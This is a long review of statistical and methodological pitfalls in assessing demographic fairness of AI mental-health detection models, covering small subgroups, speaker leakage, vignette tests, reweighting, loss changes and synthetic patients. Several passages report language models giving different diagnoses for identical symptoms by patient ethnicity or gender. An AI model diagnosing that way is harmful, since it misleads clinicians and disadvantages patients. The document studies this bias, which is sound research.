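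*Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* (Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues, 2024) used recorded Zoom interviews to classify 73 people from their faces, voices, words and estimated heart rates. Performance was better for men than women, for older than younger people and for White than Black or Asian people, each with p < 0.001, which is surprising with so few people. The tests appear to compare scores from 100 repetitions of five-fold cross-validation. If so, the p-values are evidence about repeated runs on the same 73 people rather than about patients in general. A standard correction for overlapping training sets would make the standard error about 11 times as large for 500 such splits. That correction was designed for comparing two algorithms, so it gives only a sense of scale here, and even a corrected test would not add independent patients.

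The fairness measure Jiang and colleagues used, the equalized odds ratio, is also sensitive to small numbers. It divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, once for sensitivity and once for false positives, and takes the smaller result. The maximum is 1, which means the groups have equal rates, so when the true rates are equal, chance can only lower the ratio. Suppose every group has five healthy people and a true false positive rate of 20%. With two groups, there is a 44% chance that one has no false positives while the other has some, which puts the ratio near zero. With three groups, there is a 66% chance that at least one has no false positives while another has some. Jiang and colleagues found the lowest ratios for race, the only attribute they divided into three groups, so chance may account for part of that result.

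A better method is to resample people. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of educational software, corrected intervals as narrow as ±0.001 that had been calculated as if 15 overlapping runs were independent. It used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws students from the original sample with replacement and recalculates the score. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) does the same with participants in DAIC-WOZ. But *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the bootstrap is unreliable in extremely small groups. If a model misses all three people in a group, every resample also consists of three missed people, so the interval again has no width.

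Repetition is still useful for choosing between models. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) found that repeated cross-validation made small benchmarks considerably more stable, including for fine-tuned language models, because the result depends less on one lucky split. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) shows how unstable a single split can be, using 96 model configurations on the extended version of DAIC-WOZ. The configuration that won on the official test set of 56 people came 41st in cross-validation and ranked first in only 32.3% of bootstrap samples. Rankings for a subgroup of those 56 people would be even less stable.

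### One person in both training and test data

A test can also mislead when the model has trained on passages from the same people. If a person contributes several passages and researchers assign passages to folds at random, the model can match a test passage to that person and repeat the label from training.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in recordings from DAIC-WOZ in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*. They cut the speech of 189 participants into 6,545 segments and tested the model on half of the segments from 38 speakers. One version of the model was trained only on other speakers. Another was trained on the same number of segments, but 714 of them were the test speakers' remaining segments. The first version was 59% accurate and the second 98%. Labelling every participant "not depressed" would be correct for about 70% of them, so the model may have learned almost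 nothing that applied to new people.

The second version could also identify which of the 38 speakers was talking, with 91% accuracy. Yeh and colleagues tried to stop the model from using the speaker's identity. This lowered speaker identification accuracy to 67%, but accuracy with overlapping speakers remained at 95%.

The effect on MADRS-BERT is probably much smaller, partly because a transcript identifies a person less clearly than a voice does. But the problem is not rare. Ishikawa and Duke cite a review of 66 studies, at least six of which had the same people in training and test data. Another 16 described their methods too poorly to tell.

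Leakage can hide a gap between groups as well as raise the overall score. Suppose a model's sensitivity for new people is 80% in one group and 50% in another, but it matches 90% of the ill test participants in each group to their training data and reproduces their correct labels. Its measured sensitivities are then 98% and 95%, so the gap appears to be 3 points instead of 30. Assigning all of a person's data to a single fold prevents this.

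Confidence intervals should also be based on the number of people, not passages. If a model misses all three cases in a group and each person contributed 20 passages, treating the passages as independent gives an interval for the detection rate of 0 to 6% instead of 0 to 71%.

### Testing many subgroups

If a model works equally well for everyone and researchers test 20 subgroups, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.25%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses this correction when comparing each subgroup with everyone outside that subgroup. The stricter threshold widens confidence intervals, so it takes about 147 ill people to get the margin of error that 62 would give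 at the 5% level.

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof of equal performance. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, guard against this by reporting the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap a study would detect 80% of the time. This difference is 2.8 times the standard error. For two groups with ten ill people each and true sensitivities of 80% and 50%, it is 57 points, so the study would usually miss the true 30-point gap. Young and Matthews also call two groups equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference falls inside a chosen margin.

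### What to do when a group is too small

Jiang and colleagues left groups of fewer than five people out of their comparisons. This removed two Hispanic participants and four of other races from the analysis of race, and two non-binary participants from the analysis of gender. They disclosed these exclusions, and no test could have produced a useful estimate for two people. But readers can't tell how the system performed for the excluded participants, and later researchers have no error counts for these groups to add to their own.

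Merging small groups gives a larger sample. But if a model detects 9 of 10 ill people in one group and 5 of 10 in another, the merged sensitivity is 70%, which is wrong for both. The merged figure also depends on the mix of groups in the study, so it will change at a clinic with a different mix. Merging makes most sense when there is independent evidence that the groups talk about their symptoms in similar ways.

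Pooling across studies combines people from the same demographic group while keeping different groups separate. Hospitals would only need to run the same model and share how many people in each group were ill and how many of those the model detected. They wouldn't need to share transcripts, though a count for one or two people can still reveal a diagnosis. The larger problem is that the studies may not measure the same thing. Ishikawa and Duke's five collections of interviews differ in language, questions and definition of depression. If a model's true sensitivity varies between settings with a standard deviation of 15 points, pooling four studies leaves a margin of error of about 15 points, no matter how many people each study includes.

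A hierarchical, or partially pooled, estimate borrows information from the other groups. Suppose that sensitivity is 70% overall, and researchers give this figure the weight of ten people. They add seven imaginary detections and three imaginary misses to a group's own result of 0 out of 3:

(7 + 0) ÷ (10 + 3) = 54%

The 95% range is now 28 to 79%, much narrower than before. But the method pulls every unusual group towards the average, including one that the model really does fail. The estimate also depends on the weight given to the overall figure, and is 28% if that figure counts as only two people. A full analysis estimates the weight from how much the groups differ, but with only three or four groups that estimate is little better than a guess.

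An external test set, collected elsewhere, can include enough people from the missing group without taking anyone out of the training data. But a low score on it is hard to interpret. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced two published systems, one Chinese and one Italian. Both had F1 scores of about 0.95 on their original data but did much worse on other collections. If the new test set contains only the missing group, researchers can't tell whether the group or the new setting caused the drop, so they need a comparison group from the same place. The test set also needs to be large enough, and Riley warns in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers.

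The remaining option is to report that no useful estimate is possible. This requires no calculation, but a clinic still has to decide whether to use the tool for that group, and may mistake a missing result for a good one. Where privacy allows, reporting "0 of 3 detected, interval 0 to 71%" is better than leaving a blank. It is also sensible to publish this count and interval beside a partially pooled estimate, so that readers can see how much of the estimate came from other people's data.

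### Changing only the patient's details

When a dataset has too few patients, researchers can use invented ones in counterfactual vignette tests. They write a case, change only the patient's stated demographics and compare the model's answers, as Lamparth and colleagues did with the questions in MENTAT.

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, combined two genders, four ethnic groups, three age bands, two income levels, two levels of English and two types of location into 192 patient descriptions. They attached each to six case texts, three describing clear anorexia and three ambiguous, which made 1,152 vignettes. Ten models then gave a single diagnosis for each. They diagnosed anorexia in almost all the clear cases, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous ones, the patient's ethnicity made a large difference:

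| Patient described as | Anorexia | Major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 25% |
| Black | 16% | 62% |
| Latine | 7% | 71% |
| Asian | 46% | about 16% (implied by the overall rate) |

The article describes Black patients as over six times more likely than White patients to receive a depression diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio (6.09). The rate was 2.5 times as high, which is still a very large difference for identical symptoms. The results also show that merging groups can hide differences between them. The average anorexia rate for Black, Latine and Asian patients is 23%, almost the same as for White patients, although none of the three groups has a rate close to that average.

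All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black than in White patients, so the result does not depend on one faulty system. The effect of gender was less expected, as women received fewer diagnoses than men of both anorexia (17.5% against 29.8%) and depression (37.4% against 49.1%). White women received no depression diagnosis in 720 responses, which is strange because one of the models diagnosed depression in 62% of the ambiguous cases overall. This absence also made it impossible to estimate how gender and ethnicity combined for depression. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical for every patient in a matched comparison, and they have published the vignettes, so other researchers can check this.

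The numbers of vignettes and responses make the evidence look broader than it is, because all 5,760 responses to ambiguous cases concern three texts about similar symptoms. Young and Matthews treat the case as the unit of analysis, and the smallest p-value their main test can give is 2 ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 0.03 with six cases and 0.25 with three. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about how these models treated these texts but weak evidence about other cases. The models were also fairly old, and forcing them to choose one diagnosis may have exaggerated the differences.

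Young and Matthews found much less bias in a different task. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 cases of patients in pain, 50 of them written by a clinician, and varied the patient's race and sex. Changing the patient's identity altered a model's answers only slightly more often than running the same prompt again. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction across the whole study. Pain ratings were equivalent within one point on a ten-point scale, but the results for opioid prescriptions were less precise.

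#### When a significant result does not generalise

Many vignette tests use a second language model to judge the answers, which adds another source of error. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, generated questions from simulated mental health patients and varied both the model that answered and the model that judged. Agreement between the judges was very low, with an average kappa of 0.118. Differences between patients were significant only for particular pairs of models. In one case, two judges assessed the same answers to questions written in two styles. Their assessments gave opposite, statistically significant results about which style led to more advice to see a doctor.

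Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing their agreement. This is sound advice, though their models were small and stronger judges may agree more. A significance test accounts for chance variation between answers, but not for the choice of judge.

#### What identical texts leave out

The way a test signals the patient's identity affects the result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They indicated race through a direct statement, a name, an earlier conversation or dialect (African American Vernacular English). Names and direct statements shifted the answers in similar ways (a correlation of 0.84), but dialect correlated much less with the other cues (about 0.49). For some tasks, the direction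 of the difference between Black and White users depended on the cue. A model that passes a test with stated demographics may still respond differently to a patient's dialect.

A more basic limit is that these tests hold constant what varies among real patients. A model that treats "my body is heavy" as equally strong evidence of depression in every group gives the same answer whichever group the vignette states, so it passes even if the phrase means different things in different groups. Vignettes also leave out transcription errors and unequal labels. Even the dialect version in Tonneau and colleagues' experiment, which a language model translated and an AAVE speaker reviewed, changes only how a message is worded, not which symptoms a person mentions to a stranger or how much they hold back.

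## Rebalancing, changed loss functions and synthetic patients

When researchers find a gap between groups, the easiest fixes reuse the data they already have. These fixes add no information about the people missing from the data, so a gain for a small group often comes with more false alarms or worse results for another group.

### Discarding or reweighting participants

Researchers can balance a dataset by discarding people from the larger groups or by giving people in the smaller groups more weight. In Junias and colleagues' sample from DAIC-WOZ, there are six combinations of label and ethnic group. If the published counts are group totals, these hold 21 depressed and 57 other White participants, 9 and 42 African American, and 3 and 25 Hispanic. (They add up to 157, not the stated 184.) Cutting every combination to three people would leave 18. Weighting keeps all 157 and multiplies each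 person's loss by:

weight = total number of people ÷ (number of combinations × people in this combination)

A depressed Hispanic participant then has a weight of 157 ÷ (6 × 3) = 8.7, and a White participant without depression has a weight of 0.46. Unequal weights make the results less precise, and a standard formula shows by how much:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

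Here it comes to 63, which is much better than 18. However, three people now account for one sixth of the total weight. The method assumes they are typical of everyone else like them, and a large model can still memorise these three.

Junias and colleagues cite work in which reweighting reduced bias in models of postpartum depression, but those models used tables of patient data, not language. Aguirre and colleagues narrowed the gap for men of colour in Twitter data by balancing the groups, but mostly because results for the other groups got worse.

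Perez-Toro and colleagues tried balancing short recordings in English, Spanish and Dutch by age, by gender and by both. The models had to identify people with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over the study's seven language models.

| | Labels balanced only | Also by age | Also by gender | Also by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62% | 65% | 55% | 58% |
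| Spanish | 68% | 51% | 60% | 57% |
| Dutch | 61% | 58% | 62% | 55% |
| All three | 66% | 64% | 63% | 58% |

Balancing usually lowered the scores, but this is weak evidence against it. Most of the balanced single-language experiments had test sets of only about 32 recordings, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points. The most striking gain, from 63% to 75% for the model FlanT5 in English after balancing by age, amounts to about four recordings. The article describes the scores as averages over five runs, but many of them are exact multiples of 1/32, which would be rare for such averages.

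Sample size is another problem. Perez-Toro and colleagues report setting aside 15% of the 208 recordings for testing, or about 31, but the scores in the first column are consistent with test sets of 266 recordings in English, 66 in Spanish and 86 in Dutch. If those were the test sets, the balanced models also had less training data, which could explain their lower scores. The study does not compare the gaps between groups before and after balancing, so it can't show whether balancing made the models fairer.

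### Changing the loss

Instead of changing the data, researchers can change what fine-tuning minimises. Junias and colleagues tested two alternatives to the average loss. In both, L_s is the average cross-entropy loss in group s:

worst-group loss = the largest L_s of any group

fairness-regularised loss = base loss + λ × the largest difference |L_i − L_j| between any two groups

Suppose the losses are 0.3 for White, 0.4 for African American and 0.6 for Hispanic participants. The worst-group loss is 0.6, so only Hispanic participants affect the next update. This continues until their loss falls below 0.4, when African American participants have the highest loss.

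The regularised loss includes everyone. If the base loss is the ordinary average, it is 0.39 here, and with λ = 0.3 the penalty adds 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.09. But the penalty also shrinks if the model does worse on the best-served group. Raising that group's loss by a small amount x adds x times its share of the dataset to the base loss and removes λx from the penalty, so the total falls whenever λ is larger than the group's share. Junias and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.2 to 0.4, all of which exceed the 18% share of Hispanic participants among the 157 people, so this would happen if they were the best-served group.

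The results for Mental-RoBERTa, the model they fine-tuned, were as follows. Specificity is calculated from the published sensitivity and balanced accuracy.

| Loss | Participants | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | White | 71% | 80% | 55% | 75% |
| Ordinary | African American | 46% | 96% | 71% | 71% |
| Ordinary | Hispanic | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
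| Worst-group | White | 63% | 67% | 65% | 65% |
| Worst-group | African American | 74% | 71% | 55% | 72% |
| Worst-group | Hispanic | 88% | 69% | 24% | 78% |
| Regularised | White | 98% | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Regularised | African American | 98% | 15% | 38% | 57% |
| Regularised | Hispanic | 100% | 16% | 12% | 58% |

The worst-group loss worked as intended, raising sensitivity for Hispanic participants from 0% to 88%, though about three in four of the Hispanic participants it flagged were not depressed. Applied to the 157 people, these rates mean that the model found about five more depressed African American and Hispanic participants, missed one or two more White ones, and raised about 26 more false alarms. Finding a net three or four more depressed people would justify those false alarms if being flagged led to a short follow-up interview, but not if it led to a psychiatric entry in someone's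 record.

The 88% is an average over repeated runs on the same three people. Even detecting all three would give a confidence interval of 29 to 100%, which overlaps the interval of 0 to 71% for detecting none. Lowering the ordinary model's cut-off would also have found more cases and raised more false alarms, but Junias and colleagues do not report that simpler comparison.

The rise in precision for White participants needs careful interpretation because sensitivity and specificity both fell. Precision can rise in that case only if a larger share of the people tested are depressed. The published figures imply that this share rose from about 26% in the first test to about 49% in the second, and the article does not explain why.

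#### How flagging almost everyone came to look fair

The regularised loss produced nearly equal sensitivities by flagging almost everybody, including about 84% of the people without depression. The model still scores close to perfect on the article's fairness measure, which is 1 minus the difference in sensitivity and so ignores false alarms. The article calls this measure "equalized odds", but a comparison of sensitivity alone is more commonly called "equal opportunity", the term used in *Underneath the Numbers* (Spitale, Cheong and Gunes, 2024).

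Comparing false positive rates as well would not have exposed the problem, because they were almost the same in all three groups. The way Junias and colleagues set λ probably contributed to this result. For each fold, they chose the value with the smallest sensitivity gap, and a model that flags everyone has no gap. Requiring a minimum specificity when choosing λ would have ruled out such models.

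#### The results for women and men

For gender, Junias and colleagues combined the new losses with balanced samples of 76 people. The worst-group loss raised sensitivity from 39% to 73% for men and from 53% to 82% for women, which narrowed the gender gap in sensitivity from 14 to 8 points. Specificity fell from about 95% to 68% for men and from 92% to 65% for women, so balanced accuracy hardly changed.

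After the change, precision was about 70% for both men and women, but half of the people in the balanced samples were depressed. At the article's original base rates, precision would be about 34% for men and 46% for women, down from 61% and 73%. The reported spread is also suspiciously small: women's sensitivity varied by only 0.4 points across ten random samples, although classifying just one of the 19 women differently would change it by about five points.

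### Editing the text

A gap can also arise between groups of similar size, where neither balancing the groups nor giving one extra weight addresses the cause. Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, fine-tuned a clinical language model to predict anxiety from children's health records in Cincinnati. They built a separate model for each of five ages, with roughly 3,700 to 5,000 children in each training set. Girls made up 49% of the children on average, and half of each sex had an anxiety diagnosis. The models still missed anxiety in girls more often than in boys, by an average of 9 percentage points.

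The boys' notes were about 500 words longer and came more often from specialist departments. Ive and colleagues therefore filtered the training notes, removing the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive words. This reduced the average gap by 27%, to between 6 and 7 points. Replacing names and words such as "she" with neutral ones did not help on its own. Hu and colleagues also target gender clues in their counterfactual method for recordings, but they subtract the clues' estimated effect from the model's scores.

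Results differed widely by age, which the average does not show. At age 5 the gap almost closed, but mainly because the model missed more boys (34%, up from 24%), while the rate for girls fell only from 37% to 36%. At age 10 the gap grew from 8 to 14 points. At age 15 the model missed fewer children of both sexes, especially girls, but raised more false alarms about both. Accuracy was only about 61% throughout, compared with 50% for guessing. A smaller gap is an improvement only if the worse-served group does better, so studies should publish each group's error rates before and after a correction.

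### Prompting a general model instead

Few-shot prompting puts some labelled examples in the instructions and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model cannot memorise three patients as it might during fine-tuning. Junias and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini one, three or five labelled interviews. They tried a plain instruction, one that listed signs of depression in language, and one that also told the model to treat everyone equally.

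With one example and the plain instruction, sensitivity was 74% for men and 81% for women. The instruction about equal treatment narrowed this gap from 7 percentage points to 3. But the published figures imply that the model still wrongly flagged about 38% of men and 27% of women without depression, a difference the article's fairness measure leaves out. More examples did not reliably help. With five examples and the list of signs, balanced accuracy fell to 63% for men and 69% for women, and no combination consistently narrowed the differences between ethnic groups.

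GPT-4o-mini did better than the model fine-tuned with the ordinary loss for Hispanic and African American participants. With the worst-group loss, the fine-tuned model reached a balanced accuracy of 78% for Hispanic participants, compared with at most 69% for GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o-mini stayed ahead only for African American participants. The two models were also probably not tested on the same people. The gender results imply that about 37% of the women and 22% of the men in GPT-4o-mini's test were depressed, compared with about 28% and 18% for the fine-tuned model with the ordinary loss. GPT-4o-mini's higher rates almost match those in the official training and validation sets, which fits the suspicion that people with missing scores were counted as healthy in the fine-tuned model's data.

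#### Newer models and closer comparisons

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* tested five models, including GPT-5 Mini, which is newer than GPT-4o-mini, on 555 interviews about stressful experiences, with no examples in the prompt. The labels came from structured clinical interviews. All five models classified depression more accurately in men than in women. The gap was 5 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini (87% against 82%) and 17 for Llama 3. For anxiety, GPT-5 Mini was 69% accurate for White participants and 56% for all others, while GPT-4.1 Mini was 71% accurate for both groups.

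Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 81 of the 555 people had depression. Labelling everyone as not depressed would be right 85% of the time, and the best model scored 86%. The higher accuracy for men may mean only that fewer of them were depressed. Even GPT-5 Mini is well behind today's best models, so these gaps are a poor guide to what a clinic would find now.

The clearest comparison of fine-tuning and prompting comes from a different task, detecting disparaging language in clinical notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* reports that the sensitivity of fine-tuned models differed between groups by an average of 4 points for sex, 8 for age and 5 for race. For prompted models, no average difference exceeded 1.6 points. This supports the idea that fine-tuning on an uneven dataset adds to the gaps, though recognising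 disparaging phrases is a more clearly defined task than recognising depression.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, found an advantage for fine-tuned models. They added invented descriptions such as "Black female youth" to texts, most of them Reddit posts, and measured how much the error rates varied. On posts about stress, the variation was 39% for GPT-4 and 8% for MentalRoBERTa, the same model that Junias and colleagues used. Telling general models to disregard demographics reduced their bias. Like other tests that change only the stated identity, this one can't measure how well models handle the ways different groups write.

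A small labelled dataset is still useful with a prompted model, because researchers can use it to set the cut-off. Lin found that 40 labelled participants were enough to improve accuracy considerably, but the result depended on the method. One way of recalibrating the scores left a typical sensitivity of 42%, while choosing a cut-off that identified at least 80% of the labelled cases gave 78% on new people. Setting the cut-off this way improves the overall error rate much more than a small group's, because at the proportions in Junias and colleagues' sample, 40 people would include fewer than one depressed Hispanic participant on average.

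### Synthetic patients

Researchers can also ask a language model to write the missing examples. This works best when they know what is missing, as with the severity scores that Weber and colleagues filled in for MADRS-BERT. *SynSym* (2026) describes a similar method for rare symptoms. A language model breaks a symptom such as suicidal thoughts into more specific forms, then writes expressions of each.

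Researchers can also generate whole interviews. *TalkDep* (2025) presents artificial patients with a stated age, background and severity for each symptom, and clinicians could reliably recognise the intended severity. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) adapted these profiles to add synthetic sessions to DAIC-WOZ, and fewer than 1% of these sessions failed a human check. Such checks can show that each patient is believable, but not whether the patients as a group resemble a real population.

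#### An audit of simulated populations

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) tested this second requirement. Four inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered the PHQ-8 and other questionnaires as people from 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Each model answered 30 times per combination under each of two prompts, for a total of 28,800 responses. Keough compared the scores with a national survey of American adults. The comparisons below leave out transgender personas because the survey does not record gender identity.

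| Group | Average PHQ-8 in the survey | Excess in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | +4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | +3.77 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | +3.96 |
| Asian | 2.16 | +3.92 |
| Men | 2.50 | +4.07 |
| Women | 3.44 | +3.97 |
| Low income | 4.25 | +5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | +3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | +2.75 |

The simulated patients were more depressed than real adults in every group, and 18% of them scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of real adults. But none of the 14,400 responses reached 20, the threshold for severe depression, whereas about 86 would have at the survey's rate of 0.6%.

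The simulations also changed the differences between groups. Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults in the survey but 0.13 points lower in matched simulations, which could be due to chance. The Hispanic–White difference also disappeared, while the Asian–White difference grew from 0.76 to 1.07 points. Individual cases still looked plausible, because 97% of high-scoring patients had at least one of the two core symptoms, as a diagnosis requires.

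Some of the excess comes from the choice of comparison data. The survey data end in 2018, and using figures from 2021 to 2023 reduces the excess by about one point. The low-income profiles also mentioned Medicaid, and real people on Medicaid have higher scores. Matching on Medicaid lowers that group's excess to 4.21. The prompt asked for statistically likely answers from a briefly described person, so the 30 repetitions may all be versions of a typical patient, which would explain the missing severe cases.

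Keough advises against using such output as training data. The advice applies most clearly when the model decides how ill each patient is. Researchers who specify the severity themselves, as in *TalkDep*, avoid the wrong averages, but they still depend on the model for what patients of each background would say, which the audit did not test.

#### Why more invented speech may not help

Suppose that 60% of depressed people in a small group use a certain phrase, but the language model does not know this and uses it for only 10% of its invented patients. With three real patients and 97 synthetic ones, the expected share is:

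(3 × 60% + 97 × 10%) ÷ 100 = 11.5%

The larger dataset has almost erased the only evidence of how the group speaks, even though it looks more reliable. Asking for a thousand patients would make this worse.

Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, show that changing the demographic labels of synthetic patients may add little. They took 12 artificial patients developed in English, changed only their nationality and language, and had GPT-4o-mini interview them in English, Mandarin, Hindi or Bengali. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini, then judged which of two patients was more depressed. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the intended order in 95% of the English comparisons in which it chose a patient, and in 86 to 92% of those in the other languages. A small DeepSeek model's agreement fell from 98% in English to 63% in Bengali.

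This result partly reflects the judges used. GPT-4o-mini ranked the Bengali dialogues almost as well as the English ones, so most of the signs of severity must still have been there. But a correct ranking does not show that the dialogues are realistic. Apart from the two changes, the profiles kept their original content, and no Bengali-speaking patients or clinicians took part in the ranking. A model could pass this test with patients who speak Bengali but describe depression as Americans do.

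Very few studies check whether synthetic patients improve results for the group they represent. *Improving Equity in Health Modeling with GPT4-Turbo Generated Synthetic Data* (2024) compares synthetic patients with reweighting and with separate models for each racial group, but it uses tabular data rather than conversations. It notes that earlier work on health data mostly measured overall performance. The right test uses real members of the group whose data none of the models involved were trained on.

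### Recruiting differently

Of these remedies, only targeted recruitment can supply a way of speaking that nobody in the project already knows. The case for it rests mainly on reasoning and on results from other fields, including the error curves of Rolf and colleagues. There seems to be no clinical experiment in which researchers recruited more people from a badly served group, retrained the language model and measured the change in its errors for that group.

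The nearest comparison is *PersonaHate* (2026), which uses invented hate speech. For every group tested, a small model trained on examples about that group alone did better than the same model without training. Training on about 67,000 examples covering 34 groups did better still, with an average F1 of 80% instead of 56%. The larger dataset was also more varied, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and variety. It does suggest that adding new recruits' data to a broad dataset would work better than training a separate model on their data alone.

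A clinical version would be simple to design. Researchers would set aside some of the new participants for testing, then train one model with the remaining new participants and another without them. The test group would be the expensive part because it needs dozens of people with the condition.

Community involvement can correct problems that recruitment does not, such as questions that people find insulting or guidelines that lead annotators to misread their idioms. A patient advisory board helped plan the study behind Perez-Toro and colleagues' recordings, including the speech tasks, the app and the incentives. The article does not report whether this changed who joined or how well the models worked for them. Involvement probably helps most before recording begins, because changing the loss function cannot recover answers that people never gave because a question was badly worded.

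#### Several hospitals

Working with several hospitals brings in more patients and a wider range of them, but it does not guarantee results by group. *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* combines recordings of 453 patients from ten centres, with 14 to 108 patients each. Some centres had not recorded race and ethnicity, and others were not allowed to, so nobody can calculate errors by ethnic group.

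Testing a model at a second site can at least show that it depends on its original sample. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, a model's AUC was 0.63 across sites, compared with 0.93 in an earlier study at one site. The model detected 95% of the people with depression but correctly classified only 32% of those without it. Differences in age, education and severity between the sites may explain part of the weaker performance, though the test included only 39 people.

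A model can sometimes work at new sites without training data from many sites. *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* describes a model of depression severity that was developed on fairly uniform research data and still worked in more than 2,600 people at nine other sites. Its errors were barely correlated with age (0.07) and not significantly related to sex. But it relied heavily on ratings of neuroticism and general functioning, which may carry over between hospitals better than word choice does.

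Federated learning can also hide gaps between groups. *FairFedMed* (2025), a study of medical images, distinguishes equal performance across hospitals from equal performance across demographic groups. Suppose two hospitals both have 80% majority and 20% minority patients, and the model is 85% accurate for the majority and 60% for the minority. Accuracy is then 80% at both hospitals, despite a 25-point gap between the groups. To find this gap, the hospitals have to record the same demographic categories and combine their error counts by group.

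## What studies disclose and what reporting standards ask

To judge whether a mental health model is likely to work poorly for some patients, a clinic needs to know who was in its dataset, who labelled the data and how often the model was wrong for each group. Most published studies leave out at least one of these.

### A count of 201 studies

The best evidence on disclosure comes from Bleuze and colleagues, who reviewed studies that used language models to detect or rate mental health conditions. They searched five databases for work published from 2019 to 2024, screened 2,472 records and included 201 studies. For each study, they recorded what the researchers did and, separately, anything the researchers wrote about bias or clinical usefulness.

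| What the article reports | Studies, of 201 |
|---|---|
| Number of documents, such as posts or notes | 172 (85.6%) |
| Number of participants | 79 (39.3%) |
| Any demographic information | 43 (21.4%) |
| Age | 35 (17.4%) |
| Sex or gender | 32 (15.9%) |
| Race, ethnicity or cultural background | 11 (5.5%) |
| Education | 9 (4.5%) |
| Labels from trained clinicians | 17 (8.5%) |

The number of participants is missing from 122 articles (60.7%), and 137 studies (68.2%) used the custom or unexplained labels mentioned earlier. Nearly half of the studies of English text did not name the language.

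The use of social media data explains only part of the missing demographic information. In 133 of the studies, the data were social media posts, and the researchers seldom knew the writers' age or ethnicity. But even if every study that reported demographic information were among the 68 that did not use social media, 25 of those 68 (37%) would still have reported none, and at least 57 (84%) would have left out race and ethnicity.

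A study that uses DAIC-WOZ may omit details about its participants and leave readers to look them up in the corpus's documentation. The documentation is a poor substitute, because published counts of the depressed people in DAIC-WOZ range from 42 to 57, and readers need to know which people a particular study included.

The review also has limits. Three researchers independently screened a sample of 100 records and agreed fairly well (kappas of 0.65 to 0.81), but one person extracted all the data from the included studies. Bleuze and colleagues also excluded preprints and articles in other languages, and did not rate the studies' quality.

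They expect newer articles to barely change the trends. No comparable count for 2025 and 2026 seems to exist, so this remains an assumption. In studies from 2025, Junias and colleagues and Perez-Toro and colleagues reported results by group, but both teams had set out to study bias. Weber and colleagues, who set out to build a tool, did not report results by group in their 2025 study.

### Naming a limitation and measuring it

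Of the 201 studies, 164 (82%) mention at least one theme related to bias or clinical usefulness. The share was a third in the older review by Laricheva and colleagues, which covered counselling research from 1990 to 2021. The comparison exaggerates any progress, because a study could be counted among the 164 for a single sentence about a model's running costs.

Class imbalance, meaning too few examples of one label, was the data problem researchers raised most often, in 60 studies. Representation bias, or a skewed sample, came up in 52, annotation bias in 8 and group fairness in 5.

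Only 43 studies gave any demographic information, so at least nine of the 52 must have named representation bias without describing their participants. A clinic learns almost nothing from a sentence such as "our sample may not be representative." To measure these problems, researchers need to state a target population to compare the sample with, have some labels checked independently, and count errors by group. Bleuze and colleagues cite three studies that reported results by group, two of them on depression in people with cancer.

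### What the reporting instruments cover

Researchers who want to disclose more have several templates. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed a list of questions for the creators of any dataset to answer. Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018) is a similar proposal for text and speech. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for articles about clinical prediction models, and TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts it to language models. Separate guidance was useful because, as *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out, a language model can give different answers to the same input.

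The STANDING Together recommendations deal specifically with bias in health data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) addresses them to both dataset creators and users. According to *Data Fit for Health Equity*, more than 350 people from 58 countries voted on the drafts over four rounds.

| Instrument | Participants | Labels | Results by group |
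|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Subgroups, how the creators identified them, and their sizes | How labelling was done, and whether the raw data still exist | None, since a datasheet describes a dataset and not a model |
| Data statements | Speakers' age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social position, and the variety of language | The same details for annotators, plus their training | None |
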